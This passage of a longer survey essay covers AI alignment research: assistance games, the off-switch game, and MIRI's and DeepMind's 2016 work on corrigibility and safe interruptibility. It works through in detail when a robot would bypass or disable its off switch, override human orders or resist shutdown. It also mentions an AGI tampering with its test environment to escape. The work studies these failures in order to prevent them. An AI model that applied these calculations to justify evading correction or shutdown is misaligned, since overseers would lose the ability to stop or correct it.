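Sixteen people then each did a practice round and built the same house four times, once alone and once each with the imitating assistant, AssistanceZero and an expert human, in random order. On average, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant's 1.7 and the human expert's 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For example, if it had built a wall too high and the participant removed one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

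This is good evidence that researchers can solve assistance games far larger than the early ones. It is weaker evidence that the approach beats the methods used to train commercial chatbots. The imitating assistant had only about nine recorded games with an expert to learn from. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not test full reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is hard to apply when most of an assistant's actions are single steps to the left or right. The game's reward function was also simple. The designers knew which house each simulated human wanted, so they could count correct blocks during training.

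### The assumed human

A robot can learn what people want from what they do only if it has some idea of how the two are related. In Russell's example, someone loses a chess game after making a bad move. A machine that assumed she was perfectly rational might conclude that she wanted to lose, so it needs to know that people can't calculate every line of play. But her loss alone doesn't show whether she made a mistake while trying to win or lost on purpose, for instance to please a child.

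The first version of the theory made the stronger assumption that both players follow a jointly optimal plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accepted that nobody can program a person to follow such a plan. In a follow-up simulation, they varied how rational the robot expected the human to be. The robot did best when it expected an intermediate level of rationality, because a robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from it, while one that expects perfection can't distinguish between the many preferences that would produce the same behaviour.

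Berkeley researchers have responded by learning the human model from data. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models with the behaviour of real players. After five minutes, people building alone had finished 42% of a house. One model that assumed people maximise reward had finished 96%, and one that only imitated recorded players had finished 17%. A model that combined imitation with planning had finished 44%. Models of this type generally produced the best assistants, while the reward-maximising models produced the worst.

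This answer is convincing for Minecraft, where researchers can give people a plan and check the model against what they build. It is less convincing for the decisions Russell cares about most, because nobody has a similar plan of what a person wants from her life to check the model against. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts assistance games to language models that ask clarifying questions, but still requires a fixed model of the user. It makes the test more realistic by giving the assistant a model of the user that differs from the program playing the user.

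### People who disagree or change

The basic game has one human with one set of preferences. Suppose instead that the robot makes supplies for two people, and that θ is 0.2 for Ann and 0.8 for Ben. If the robot adds their rewards together, 50 of each item is worth 50 + 50 = 100, while 90 of either item is worth only 72 + 18 = 90. But if Ben cares twice as much about office supplies as Ann does, 50 of each is worth 50 + 100 = 150, and 90 paperclips are worth 18 + 144 = 162. Ben would make the same choices on his own in both cases, so the robot can't learn which calculation is right by watching him.

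Economists and philosophers have long argued about such comparisons. Russell presents them as a research problem that AI now shares with economics and philosophy. He includes in the same group the questions of how to treat the preferences of evil people and the desire to be better off than others. His group has extended the mathematics to several humans, but the extension still requires a rule for weighing one person against another.

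Preferences also change, whereas θ in the original game stays fixed. Russell asks whether a machine in 2022 should serve the preferences a person has then or those she will have in 2035. He also warns that a machine might gradually make people's preferences easier to satisfy. This would be a kind of reward hacking that acts on the human, and uncertainty about a fixed θ would not prevent it.

### How the large laboratories trained their models

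The companies that build the most capable models mostly relied on human feedback and other rewards instead of assistance games. Christiano and his co-authors had described learning from human preferences as a special case of the Berkeley game. In practice, though, the resulting system maximises a learned score, which is close to what Russell calls the standard model.

In 2022 Russell thought the field would likely move back towards his approach over the next decade, relying less on end-to-end training of neural networks and more on systems with explicit logic and probabilities, though he noted that this view was far from universal. Four years later the strongest systems are still large neural networks, and nobody can inspect one to find out what it is uncertain about.

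Laidlaw and colleagues reply that an assistance game would avoid some faults of training on human feedback. People can be fooled into approving of an unhelpful answer, so training on their approval can reward deception. Training on ratings of single answers also gives a model little reason to ask what the user meant. In an assistance game, the payoff depends on whether the user gets what she wanted, so it may be worth using a turn to ask a question that leads to better help several turns later.

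They propose treating each message in a chat as an action. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would try to help, and another language model that knew the task would judge the result. For programming, hidden tests could replace the judge, which would give the assistant a reason to look for bugs that the user hadn't noticed. This might well produce assistants that ask better questions. But the designer would again have written the objective, as tests or as instructions to a judge, and a model could learn to satisfy it without helping the user.

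## The off-switch game

The best-known theorem from Russell's group concerns whether a machine would let someone switch it off. Russell had summarized the worry as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". By Omohundro's argument about self-preservation, a robot sent for coffee has a reason to keep people away from its switch. Others had replied that a machine would resist only if somebody programmed it to protect itself. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this informal dispute into a mathematical problem small enough to solve completely.

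### The robot's three options

A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human, where U may be positive or negative. The human knows U but cannot simply write it down for the robot, which has only a probability for each possible value. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass the human, for instance by disabling its off switch.
- It can defer, which means announcing the action and waiting while the human decides whether to press the switch.
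- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

As in Berkeley's other games between a human and a robot, both players get the same payoff:

| Robot's choice | Human would press the switch | Human would not press it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | U | U |
| Defer | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Let π(U) be the probability that the human lets the action go ahead when it is worth U. The robot's incentive to defer is the expected value of deferring minus the expected value of its best alternative:

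Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0}

If Δ is positive, the robot does best to leave the switch alone.

### Why deferring pays

Suppose that the human is rational, so that she allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative. The proof then takes four steps:

1. Deferring pays U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative. In other words, it pays whichever of U and 0 is larger.
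2. For every possible value of U, this payoff is at least as good as U, which the robot would get by acting, and at least as good as 0, which it would get by switching itself off.
3. What holds for every value also holds on average, so Δ cannot be negative.
4. If the robot thinks that U might be positive and might be negative, deferring is strictly better than both alternatives. It avoids the losses that acting would risk and keeps the gains that switching off would give up.

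For example, suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. A rational human would allow the good action and stop the bad one, so deferring has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8, and Δ is 8 − 4 = 4.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard theorem about the value of information, that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average. Someone buying a used car loses nothing by accepting a free inspection, since she can ignore the result. The human's decision is like that inspection because it shows whether U is positive. The robot in the example should accept up to 4 points' worth of delay to get this information.

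This argument holds only if the human's decision to press the off switch depends on U. If lightning disabled the robot half the time while it waited, waiting would be worth only 2, and the robot would do better to act at once. A robot that regards the human as a source of random interruptions therefore has the same incentive as before to bypass her.

### People who make mistakes

Now suppose that the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whatever the stakes. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out the robot's best choice for errors of this kind and for any beliefs the robot might have. In the example, the human allows the good action with probability 1 − e and the bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth

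0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e.

Acting is still worth 4, so the robot overrides the human once e exceeds 1/3. The threshold falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident:

| Probability that the action is worth +10 | Acting | Deferring | Robot overrides if e exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 − 12e | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5e | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |
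| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10e | 0% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that a robot that is certain of U gains nothing from deferring, and will defer only if it believes the human never errs. They regarded some overrides as correct. If a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool alone, giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car's task is clear and the child is a poor judge of whether the car is doing it. But an overconfident robot would apply the same calculation to a competent adult.

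The kind of mistake also matters. Wängberg and colleagues let the human's error rate differ between good and bad actions. In the example, a human who never stops a good action but misses every bad one makes deferring worth 8 − 4 = 4, the same as acting. The robot therefore gains from overriding people only if they sometimes stop good actions, however often they fail to stop bad ones.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people err mostly when little is at stake. Their "noisily rational" human allows the action with probability

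π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where a larger β means more mistakes. With β at 10, she wrongly stops the good action 27% of the time and wrongly allows the bad one 12% of the time. Deferring is worth about 5.4, so the robot still defers. With β at 20 these rates rise to 38% and 27%, deferring is worth only 3.9, and the robot acts.

If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive becomes

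Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C).

Here π′(U) is how fast the chance of permission rises as the action gets better, and P(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The subtracted term is the loss the robot would expect if the human overruled it at random. Uncertainty, measured by σ², increases the incentive to defer only to the extent that the human's decisions follow U.

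Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot generates the most value when its uncertainty matches its evidence, and that exaggerating the uncertainty makes it less useful. The loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from, because it becomes worse at deciding which one to propose.

### Learned preferences and the cost of asking

In the original game, the robot's beliefs about U are given. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, added a step in which the robot learns them. The human first sends a message comparing options, for instance that she prefers one amount of butter in a risotto to another. The robot estimates her tastes from these comparisons, then decides whether to cook a new recipe, defer to her or do nothing. As in the earlier results, if the human sometimes makes mistakes, a robot with no uncertainty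 never defers, while an uncertain robot may or may not.

Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy comparisons. Robots that kept track of their uncertainty, even roughly, sometimes deferred. A robot that kept only its best estimate, which the researchers treat as equivalent to an ordinary neural network, never did. The researchers conclude that designers should avoid models with no measure of uncertainty, because such models risk disabling their own off switch.

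The simulation is weak evidence about real neural networks, since the theorem already guaranteed that a robot without uncertainty would not defer. The game also does not distinguish acting without asking from disabling the switch. A car that brakes without consulting its driver has not deferred, but the driver can still turn it off. Most useful machines should act without asking and remain easy to stop, but the game does not include that option.

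The theorem also requires that the robot incur no penalty for asking. Freedman and Gleave (2022) pointed out in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* that the result depends heavily on this assumption. In the worked example with a rational human, the robot should act without asking if the penalty for the interruption exceeds 4 points. A robot that is certain of U should act without asking if there is any penalty. Benavoli and colleagues reach the same conclusion about robots that are certain of U, and suggest that people who value the switch should not penalise a robot for consulting them.

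### When the robot knows something the human does not

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped the assumption that the human knows everything relevant. Russell was one of the co-authors. In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and her AI assistant knows whether the code for the job is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

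| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human should allow the code on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code immediately and waits only with modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So the best assistant sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational human who shares its goal.

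Giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In another version of the example, the assistant always waits when the human can see only the first digit of her version number. When she can see the whole number, the best plan is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking. Garber and colleagues found that if the assistant can tell the human everything it has observed, it can always defer without any loss. A short message may not be enough, and in some games a slightly larger set of possible messages makes the assistant defer less.

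These overrides raise the payoff the human shares with the assistant, so in the game they are good for her. They are worrying only if that payoff leaves out something she cares about.

### A robot with the wrong model

Carey (2017) considered programming errors in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, which MIRI supported. In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error that makes the robot value the risky action at 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54.

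The faulty robot is uncertain about θ, as Russell recommends, and can learn about it from the human's orders. This does not help, because the risky action looks better to the robot than the safe one whatever θ is. An order to shut down makes no difference either, because the robot values shutting down at 0. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the human loses 50, which lowers her average result by 2.5. The other cases cannot make up for this, because the best possible result in them is 2.

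The result changes if engineers wire the switch so the robot must obey it. The human can order the safe action and press the switch if the robot does something else. She then gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can find a route where nobody can reach the switch, it will take that route, and the losses return.

None of this contradicts the theorem, which assumes that the robot reasons correctly about what the human wants. Carey objected that an off switch is for emergencies in which other safeguards have failed, and that a faulty model of the human is one such emergency. He concluded that the Berkeley theorems "are no substitute for a working shutdown button". He recommended a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify. It would work even if the rest of the program contained serious errors, and the robot would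 have no incentive to remove it. He thought it feasible to describe such a system within Berkeley's framework.

Berkeley researchers had already begun to study wrong models. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a person who gives a robot a series of orders in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). The robot infers her preferences from the orders and decides whether to follow each one. They proved that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise, some disobedience serves her better. For example, a self-driving car should give up control to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but not to a child who switches on manual driving by accident.

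That proof also assumes a correct model, so Milli and colleagues ran simulations with incorrect ones. A robot whose model omitted some of the things the person cared about disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than a robot that obeyed blindly. A robot whose model added irrelevant concerns obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the blindly obedient one. Designers should therefore err on the side of including too many possible concerns.

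Milli and colleagues also proposed a test for concerns missing from a robot's model. The robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally, then checks how many its model would have led it to follow. If too few, it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this helped robots whose models left something out and did not harm the others. Carey replied with the example of a robot that cannot tell a good action from a bad one and records both as the same action. It appears to predict every order perfectly, passes the test and takes the bad action from then on.

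Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should make them "err on the side of obedience". This is sensible engineering advice, but it means designers must build in some of the deference that, in the original theorem, followed from the robot's own reasoning.

### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky raised an objection that applies even to a robot with no bugs. An uncertain robot defers because the human knows something it does not, but it could learn what she knows and then stop deferring. The original game excludes this possibility because the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged in their conclusion that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

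If the robot in the worked example could give up 1 point to find out for itself whether the action is good, disabling the switch and investigating would be worth 8 − 1 = 7 points. Deferring to a human who errs 10% of the time would be worth 8 − 1.2 = 6.8 points, so the robot would disable the switch.

If the robot then correctly works out what the human wants, she is slightly better off. Yudkowsky's concern is that it will reach the wrong answer. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour, so it asks. Once it learns the answer is red, it has no further use for people and makes red paperclips.

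The article also included an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky. Russell objected that such an AI could exist only if its designers had given zero probability to every other account of what people want. He said he would not allow this, and that the AI would otherwise remain cautious and keep asking permission. He added that if the designers excluded the truth but included something 0.1% different, people might still get 99.9% of the possible benefit, far more than they could achieve alone. He also defended having a machine work out the objective, comparing it to writing down a correct method for finding square roots, which is real progress over guessing the root of a trillion-digit number.

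Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences would be much simpler than a full list of them, but replied that the AI can stop deferring before it is certain. It stops when further evidence is no longer worth collecting, and if it can foresee that point, it has a reason to protect itself now. He expected any learning rule people currently know how to write to settle on an answer far from what they value. A perfect rule would produce an AI that does what people want, but even that AI would not let them edit the rule.

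According to the article, the disagreement depends on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. Russell's 99.9% figure does not settle this, because it assumes that a small error in the objective causes only a small loss. His own argument about optimisation casts doubt on this assumption, since a system whose objective leaves out one variable may push that variable to an extreme. Yudkowsky predicted that every known rule would go badly wrong in future systems, but he did not prove this in the exchange.

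*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives a small example of a robot that a person cannot correct, even though its designers included the person's true goal among the possibilities it considers. A human and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. At one point, someone who wants the first shape would put the next block at the side, while someone who wants the second would be equally likely to put it at the side or on top. Suppose the human wants the first shape and the robot thinks this 30% likely. If she puts the block at the side, the robot's estimate rises to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or 46%, so it still builds the second shape. If she puts the block on top, the robot becomes more confident that she wants the second shape. Whenever the robot starts with more than two-thirds belief in the second shape, neither placement will stop it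 from building that shape.

The robot makes this mistake because it interprets her moves as those of someone building alone. A robot that treats her moves partly as signals, like the one in the soup and sandwich game, would infer from a block at the side that she wants the first shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that this works in a limited class of games. The example supports Russell's view that better reasoning about people can make a robot easier to correct, but it also shows that a robot can make mistakes even when the truth is among the possibilities it considers.

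Other researchers have looked for ways to keep the switch working that depend less on what a robot believes about people. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives an agent five separate objectives in strict order of priority, with deference and keeping the switch accessible ranked above the task. It proves that such an agent accepts correction in a single round of the game studied by Garber and colleagues. When the agent has to learn the objectives from data, the paper guarantees only a limit on the probability of failure, and that limit depends on how accurately the agent has learned them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley for an agent with no preference between running for a longer and a shorter time. Such an agent would not need to be uncertain about its objective.

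## How the older safety institutes rewrote their agenda for machine learning

MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had done the most to spread the early framing of AI safety. In 2016 researchers at both turned to machine learning systems like those Google and OpenAI were building.

### MIRI's second agenda

Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein had drafted MIRI's first agenda, *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, in 2014. They thought most of the work of aligning smarter-than-human systems (making them act as people intend) would be difficult if not impossible before anyone had a working design for one, so they chose problems that would arise in almost any sufficiently advanced system. Many were in logic and decision theory, such as how to reason with probabilities about unproved mathematical statements.

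In May 2016 MIRI (2016) announced a second agenda, which would take up about half of its research time. Jessica Taylor led it, working with Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch. They asked what would follow if techniques similar to the machine learning of the time produced artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches people in general reasoning. MIRI treated this as a working assumption, and its older agenda still included no guess about what advanced AI would look like. In slides for an August workshop, MIRI (2016) added two assumptions: that AGI might arrive within 20 years, and that researchers could usefully study "task-directed" AI, which carries out limited jobs instead of trying to improve the whole world.

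The agenda paper is *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016). It covers eight topics:

1. Inductive ambiguity identification: a system should notice when its training data do not settle the right answer, and ask.
2. Robust human imitation: a system should do a difficult task as a trusted person would. If engineers train it to fool a second program that understands only grammar, it will learn only to write grammatically.
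3. Informed oversight: a supervisor can be cleverer than a system and still fail to notice that its novel is plagiarised, because copying is easier than detecting copies. The system might have to submit a report on its sources with each novel.
4. Generalisable environmental goals: a system should put a sandwich in the room, and not a photograph of one in front of its camera and a rock of the same weight on its scale.
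5. Conservative concepts: a system that makes screwdrivers should make ordinary ones, even if tiny ones are cheaper and still count as screwdrivers.
6. Impact measures: a system that builds a house should not strip the neighbours' houses for materials.
7. Mild optimisation: a system should stop once it has achieved its goal pretty well.
8. Averting instrumental incentives: a system should have no reason to deceive its operators, compete for resources or resist shutdown.

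Several of these overlap with the problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", partly because Christiano had suggested many of the initial ideas.

Taylor and colleagues set a much stricter standard than most machine learning research. A solution had to work on systems far more capable than any in 2016, so it could not depend on a system failing to discover some fact or think of some strategy. They also wanted guarantees of the form "after a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes". MIRI was studying a different kind of machine but still preparing for the very capable agent of the early framing.

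### Noticing that the data are ambiguous

Taylor and colleagues illustrate the first topic with an old parable. The US army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it does suspiciously well. But all the Soviet tanks were photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, so the network has learned to measure brightness. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich told them of a similar case in his laboratory. A program there had learned to classify insects by the size of bubbles in the microscope slides, because the slides for different insects were made on different days.

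More photographs of the same sort would not help, since they would fit both rules equally well. The program needs to detect that its examples include no American tank in sunshine, and query a person about that case. Taylor and colleagues considered this the same technical challenge as distributional shift.

The existing method closest to what they wanted was "Knows What It Knows" learning, or KWIK. The program keeps a list of every rule that fits the data so far. It classifies a picture only if all the rules agree, and otherwise asks a person. Suppose it starts with four rules, which sort the pictures by tank type, brightness, season and camera angle. A bright picture of an American tank makes the first two disagree, so the program asks. The answer, "American", eliminates the brightness rule. Every question eliminates at least one rule, so the program asks at most three. If one of the four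 rules is right, the program never makes a mistake, because that rule stays on the list and must agree with any answer the program gives.

MIRI wanted this kind of guarantee, but it holds only if the right rule is on the list from the start. If that rule is missing, the remaining rules can all give the same wrong answer, and the program will not ask a question. Berkeley's robots have the same problem when their prior leaves out something people value. A variant of KWIK can handle some missing rules, but the number of questions may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions in the data. If it doubled with each dimension, 20 dimensions would require about a million questions. Efficient versions of KWIK existed only for simple sets of rules, not for neural networks.

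A less demanding engineer could use conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one about 95% of the time. Taylor and colleagues rejected this because a single error might be intolerable, and over 10,000 decisions the set would miss the right answer about 500 times. That error rate could be acceptable in many products if people checked the results, which is one reason a company might not have done MIRI's version of the research.

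### Optimising less

Mild optimisation addresses the paperclip maximiser directly. Bostrom had suggested a system that "satisfices", meaning it accepts any plan that is good enough. Taylor and colleagues describe a flaw in this idea that he had acknowledged. If a system is told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a 99.9% chance of success, the first plan it considers may be to make as many as physically possible. That plan meets the target, so the system has no reason to look for a more modest one.

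Taylor had proposed "quantilisation" in 2015. A quantiliser ranks the available plans by how likely they are to succeed, then picks one at random from, say, the top 1%. If one of 10,000 plans would be disastrous in a way the designers have not foreseen, a system that picks any plan at random has a 0.01% chance of choosing it. A quantiliser picks from the top 100 plans, so its chance is at most 1%. A maximiser always takes the top plan, so it is certain to choose the disastrous one if that plan ranks first.

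The quantiliser therefore multiplies the risk of a random choice by at most 100, even if the designers are completely wrong about which plans are dangerous. But this is reassuring only if a random choice is very safe and a plan from the top 1% will probably work. Quantilisation gives less protection on more ambitious tasks, which are the ones for which people would most want a very capable system. If only one plan in a million would work, the system has to choose from the top millionth, and the risk can be a million times that of a random choice.

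Taylor and colleagues also proposed an experiment that any reinforcement learning group could have run. Researchers would build Atari-style games with deliberate glitches and look for agents that score well without exploiting the glitches.

### The shutdown problem

On the eighth topic, Taylor and colleagues raised Yudkowsky's worry that a Berkeley-style robot might become confidently wrong about what people want. For instance, it might conclude that people value only the sensation of pleasure, then acquire resources to put as many people as possible on opiates.

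MIRI had earlier studied part of this topic as the shutdown problem, in the 2015 paper *Corrigibility* by Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong. The problem is to design an agent that stops when someone presses a button and has no incentive to prevent or cause the press. MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) defines a corrigible agent as one that recognises it is flawed or unfinished and helps its operators to maintain, improve or replace it.

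If an agent expects 10 points from finishing its task and 3 from shutting down when told to, it gains 7 by keeping people away from the shutdown button. If the designers raise the shutdown reward to 15, the agent gains 5 by frightening someone into pressing the button. Armstrong's proposal, utility indifference, adds a correction that makes the two outcomes equal. With the original shutdown reward of 3, the correction is 7 points, so the agent gets 10 whether it finishes or shuts down and has no reason to influence the button.

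But an agent that is indifferent to the button also has no reason to keep it working. If the wire came loose, the agent would not give up even a fraction of a point to repair it. Taylor and colleagues wanted an agent that would preserve its operators' ability to correct it and have reasonable beliefs about how its actions affect the button. They knew of no design that met all these conditions. Soares and his co-authors had presented the button as a toy model for studying bad incentives in general. According to a passage quoted in *Outdated*, a notebook on interruptibility, they did not expect to "literally install a shutdown button in a physical agent".

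### How interruptions affect learning

Soares and his co-authors had considered an agent that plans around its shutdown button. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, took up the narrower problem of an agent that learns from being stopped.

In their example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, and the robot gets no reward. This lowers the average reward for carrying boxes to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors. The person only wanted to keep the robot dry. The robot should learn what it would have learned if nobody had interrupted it.

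Orseau and Armstrong first change what an interruption is. Instead of altering the robot's surroundings, the operator temporarily takes over its choice of actions. If π is the agent's own policy and π_INT is the policy that the operator imposes, then in state s the agent takes action a with probability

θ · I(s) · π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θ · I(s)) · π(a|s).

I(s) is the probability that the system calls for an interruption in state s, and θ is the probability that the agent obeys. An agent is safely interruptible if, after enough learning, its own policy is the best one for a world without interruptions, even though it was interrupted while learning.

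Whether this happens depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that keep a table of estimates, Q(s, a), of how much total reward follows from taking action a in state s. After each step, which brings reward r and leads to a new state s′, they move the estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), using the best action available in the new state.
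- Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), using the action that the agent actually takes there.

Orseau and Armstrong prove the difference with a tiny world in which γ is 0.5. The agent can stay in a safe place and earn 0.9 at every step, for a discounted total of 1.8. It can also pass through a second place and earn 1 at every step, for a total of 2, but there the operator may force it to take an action that pays 0. Suppose that in the second place the agent values its preferred action at 2 and the forced action at 1. On the step that takes it there, it earns 1 and updates its estimate:

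| | Operator does not interrupt | Operator interrupts |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 |
| Sarsa | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 |

With interruptions half the time, Sarsa's target averages 1.75, and it falls further as the lower estimates feed into later ones. Because this is less than 1.8, Sarsa learns to avoid the place where people interrupt it. Q-learning still learns to choose that place, because its target doesn't depend on what the operator made it do. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by having it update with an action drawn from its own policy whenever the operator takes over, a version they call Safe-Sarsa.

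### What the interruptibility result leaves out

The proof requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, which it cannot do if the operator always stops it in the same place. The agent must therefore sometimes ignore the button. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, it obeys with probability 1 − 1/√n on the nth visit to a state, which is 90% on the 100th visit and 99% on the 10,000th. This makes the button a poor emergency stop, and Orseau and Armstrong left open whether the probability could rise faster.

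The guarantee for Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa also covers only finite worlds in which the agent can always get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. It holds only in the long run, and only for interruptions that come through the built-in channel. If someone picks up the robot and carries it indoors, Q-learning will learn from that as it would from any other event in the robot's surroundings. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward function is correct, and they do not make the agent protect its button, so it might still break the button by accident.

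"Safely Interruptible Agents" left open whether every kind of algorithm could be adapted to allow safe interruption, and mentioned policy search as an uncertain case. Policy search adjusts the policy directly instead of keeping a table of values. Developers later used mostly methods of this type to train language models on human feedback.

Orseau and Armstrong responded to Omohundro and Bostrom by proving a weaker version of the result for an idealised agent. This agent learns to act well in every deterministic world a computer could simulate. No one could build it, but it is a counterexample to the claim that any sufficiently intelligent agent must resist being stopped. The proof does not show that agents designed without this precaution would accept interruption.

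Orseau and Armstrong's abstract mentions a human operator who presses "the big red button", and the phrase shaped the coverage. One blog presented the idea to general readers under the headline *Researchers creating big red button to prevent AI from causing harm*. The paper, however, assumed that the button existed and studied what an agent learns when people use it. MIRI (2016) was pleased with the reception, and listed positive reactions from the press and from Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, among its signs that safety research was going "(relatively) mainstream".

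### The colloquium series

From 27 May to 17 June 2016, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute held a series of talks and weekend workshops at MIRI's offices in Berkeley, timed to end just before a major machine learning conference. MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)* lists a theme for each week:

| Week | Theme | Some of the speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transparency | Stuart Russell, Tom Dietterich, Alan Fern, Francesca Rossi |
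| 2 | Robustness and error-tolerance | Stefano Ermon, Paul Christiano, Bart Selman, Jessica Taylor |
| 3 | Preference specification | Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Jan Leike, Tom Everitt |
| 4 | Agent models and multi-agent dilemmas | Michael Wellman, Stuart Armstrong, Andrew Critch |

Russell opened the series by arguing that AI needed to be fundamentally reoriented towards provably beneficial systems, and Hadfield-Menell presented the off-switch game. Other talks had little to do with superintelligence. Ermon, from Stanford, spoke about accuracy guarantees for statistical inference, and Wellman, from Michigan, discussed trading programs already operating in financial markets. But Jim Babcock described how an AGI might tamper with its test environment to reach the internet or change the results.

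The programme shows that established academics were willing to spend time at MIRI. It is weaker evidence that they accepted MIRI's view of the risk, since many of them could present research they were already doing.

### MIRI's view of current systems

MIRI welcomed "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" but had different priorities. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2016), the Google paper started with the long-term problems most applicable to existing systems, because these were easiest to connect to other research. MIRI's older agenda started with the least understood problems, which seemed likely to need the most work and to change how researchers saw the other problems. Taylor's agenda fell between the two. MIRI thought the most long-term and poorly understood questions would be almost entirely neglected without its work.

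The new agenda made slow progress. MIRI classed most of the agenda's topics under error tolerance and value specification. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reports how Soares, by then its director, rated progress in each area on a scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). He had predicted 3 for both areas in 2016, but afterward he gave error tolerance 1 and value specification 2. He gave the older work on logical uncertainty 5. For 2017, he predicted only 1 for both error tolerance and value specification.

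Taylor stopped working on the agenda and explained why in *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda*. Her main explanation was that the problems were very difficult. The team had chosen them because they seemed important and plausibly solvable, but had no strong intuition about how to solve them. The problems also proved unsuited to pure theory, because it was often unclear what mathematical statement would count as a solution. Taylor had spent much of the time on other things, so the agenda never received the effort that MIRI had announced.

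Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind made faster progress on related problems over the same period, but they accepted methods that usually worked, without guarantees. Their success therefore doesn't show that MIRI's version of the problems was solvable.

By 2017, MIRI's staff thought it more likely that AGI would come soon and resemble present-day machine learning, but MIRI did not conclude that it should run more experiments on existing systems. Its *2018 update: our new research directions* (2018) argued that even major progress on the robustness of current systems would leave an AGI built on similar principles "too opaque to align in practice". MIRI began looking for new foundations for optimisation as an alternative to gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks. It planned to test its ideas in software but keep most of the results private.

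These two views are hard to combine. If AGI was likely to come soon from existing methods, an alternative would help only if the companies building AGI adopted it or learned from it in time. MIRI hoped to clear up basic confusions about concepts such as "optimisation" and pass on that understanding before anyone built AGI. It did not expect its methods to compete with ordinary machine learning on speed or efficiency. By the time of *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* (2024), MIRI had turned towards policy and public outreach.

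## Conference workshops and the White House meeting of 2016

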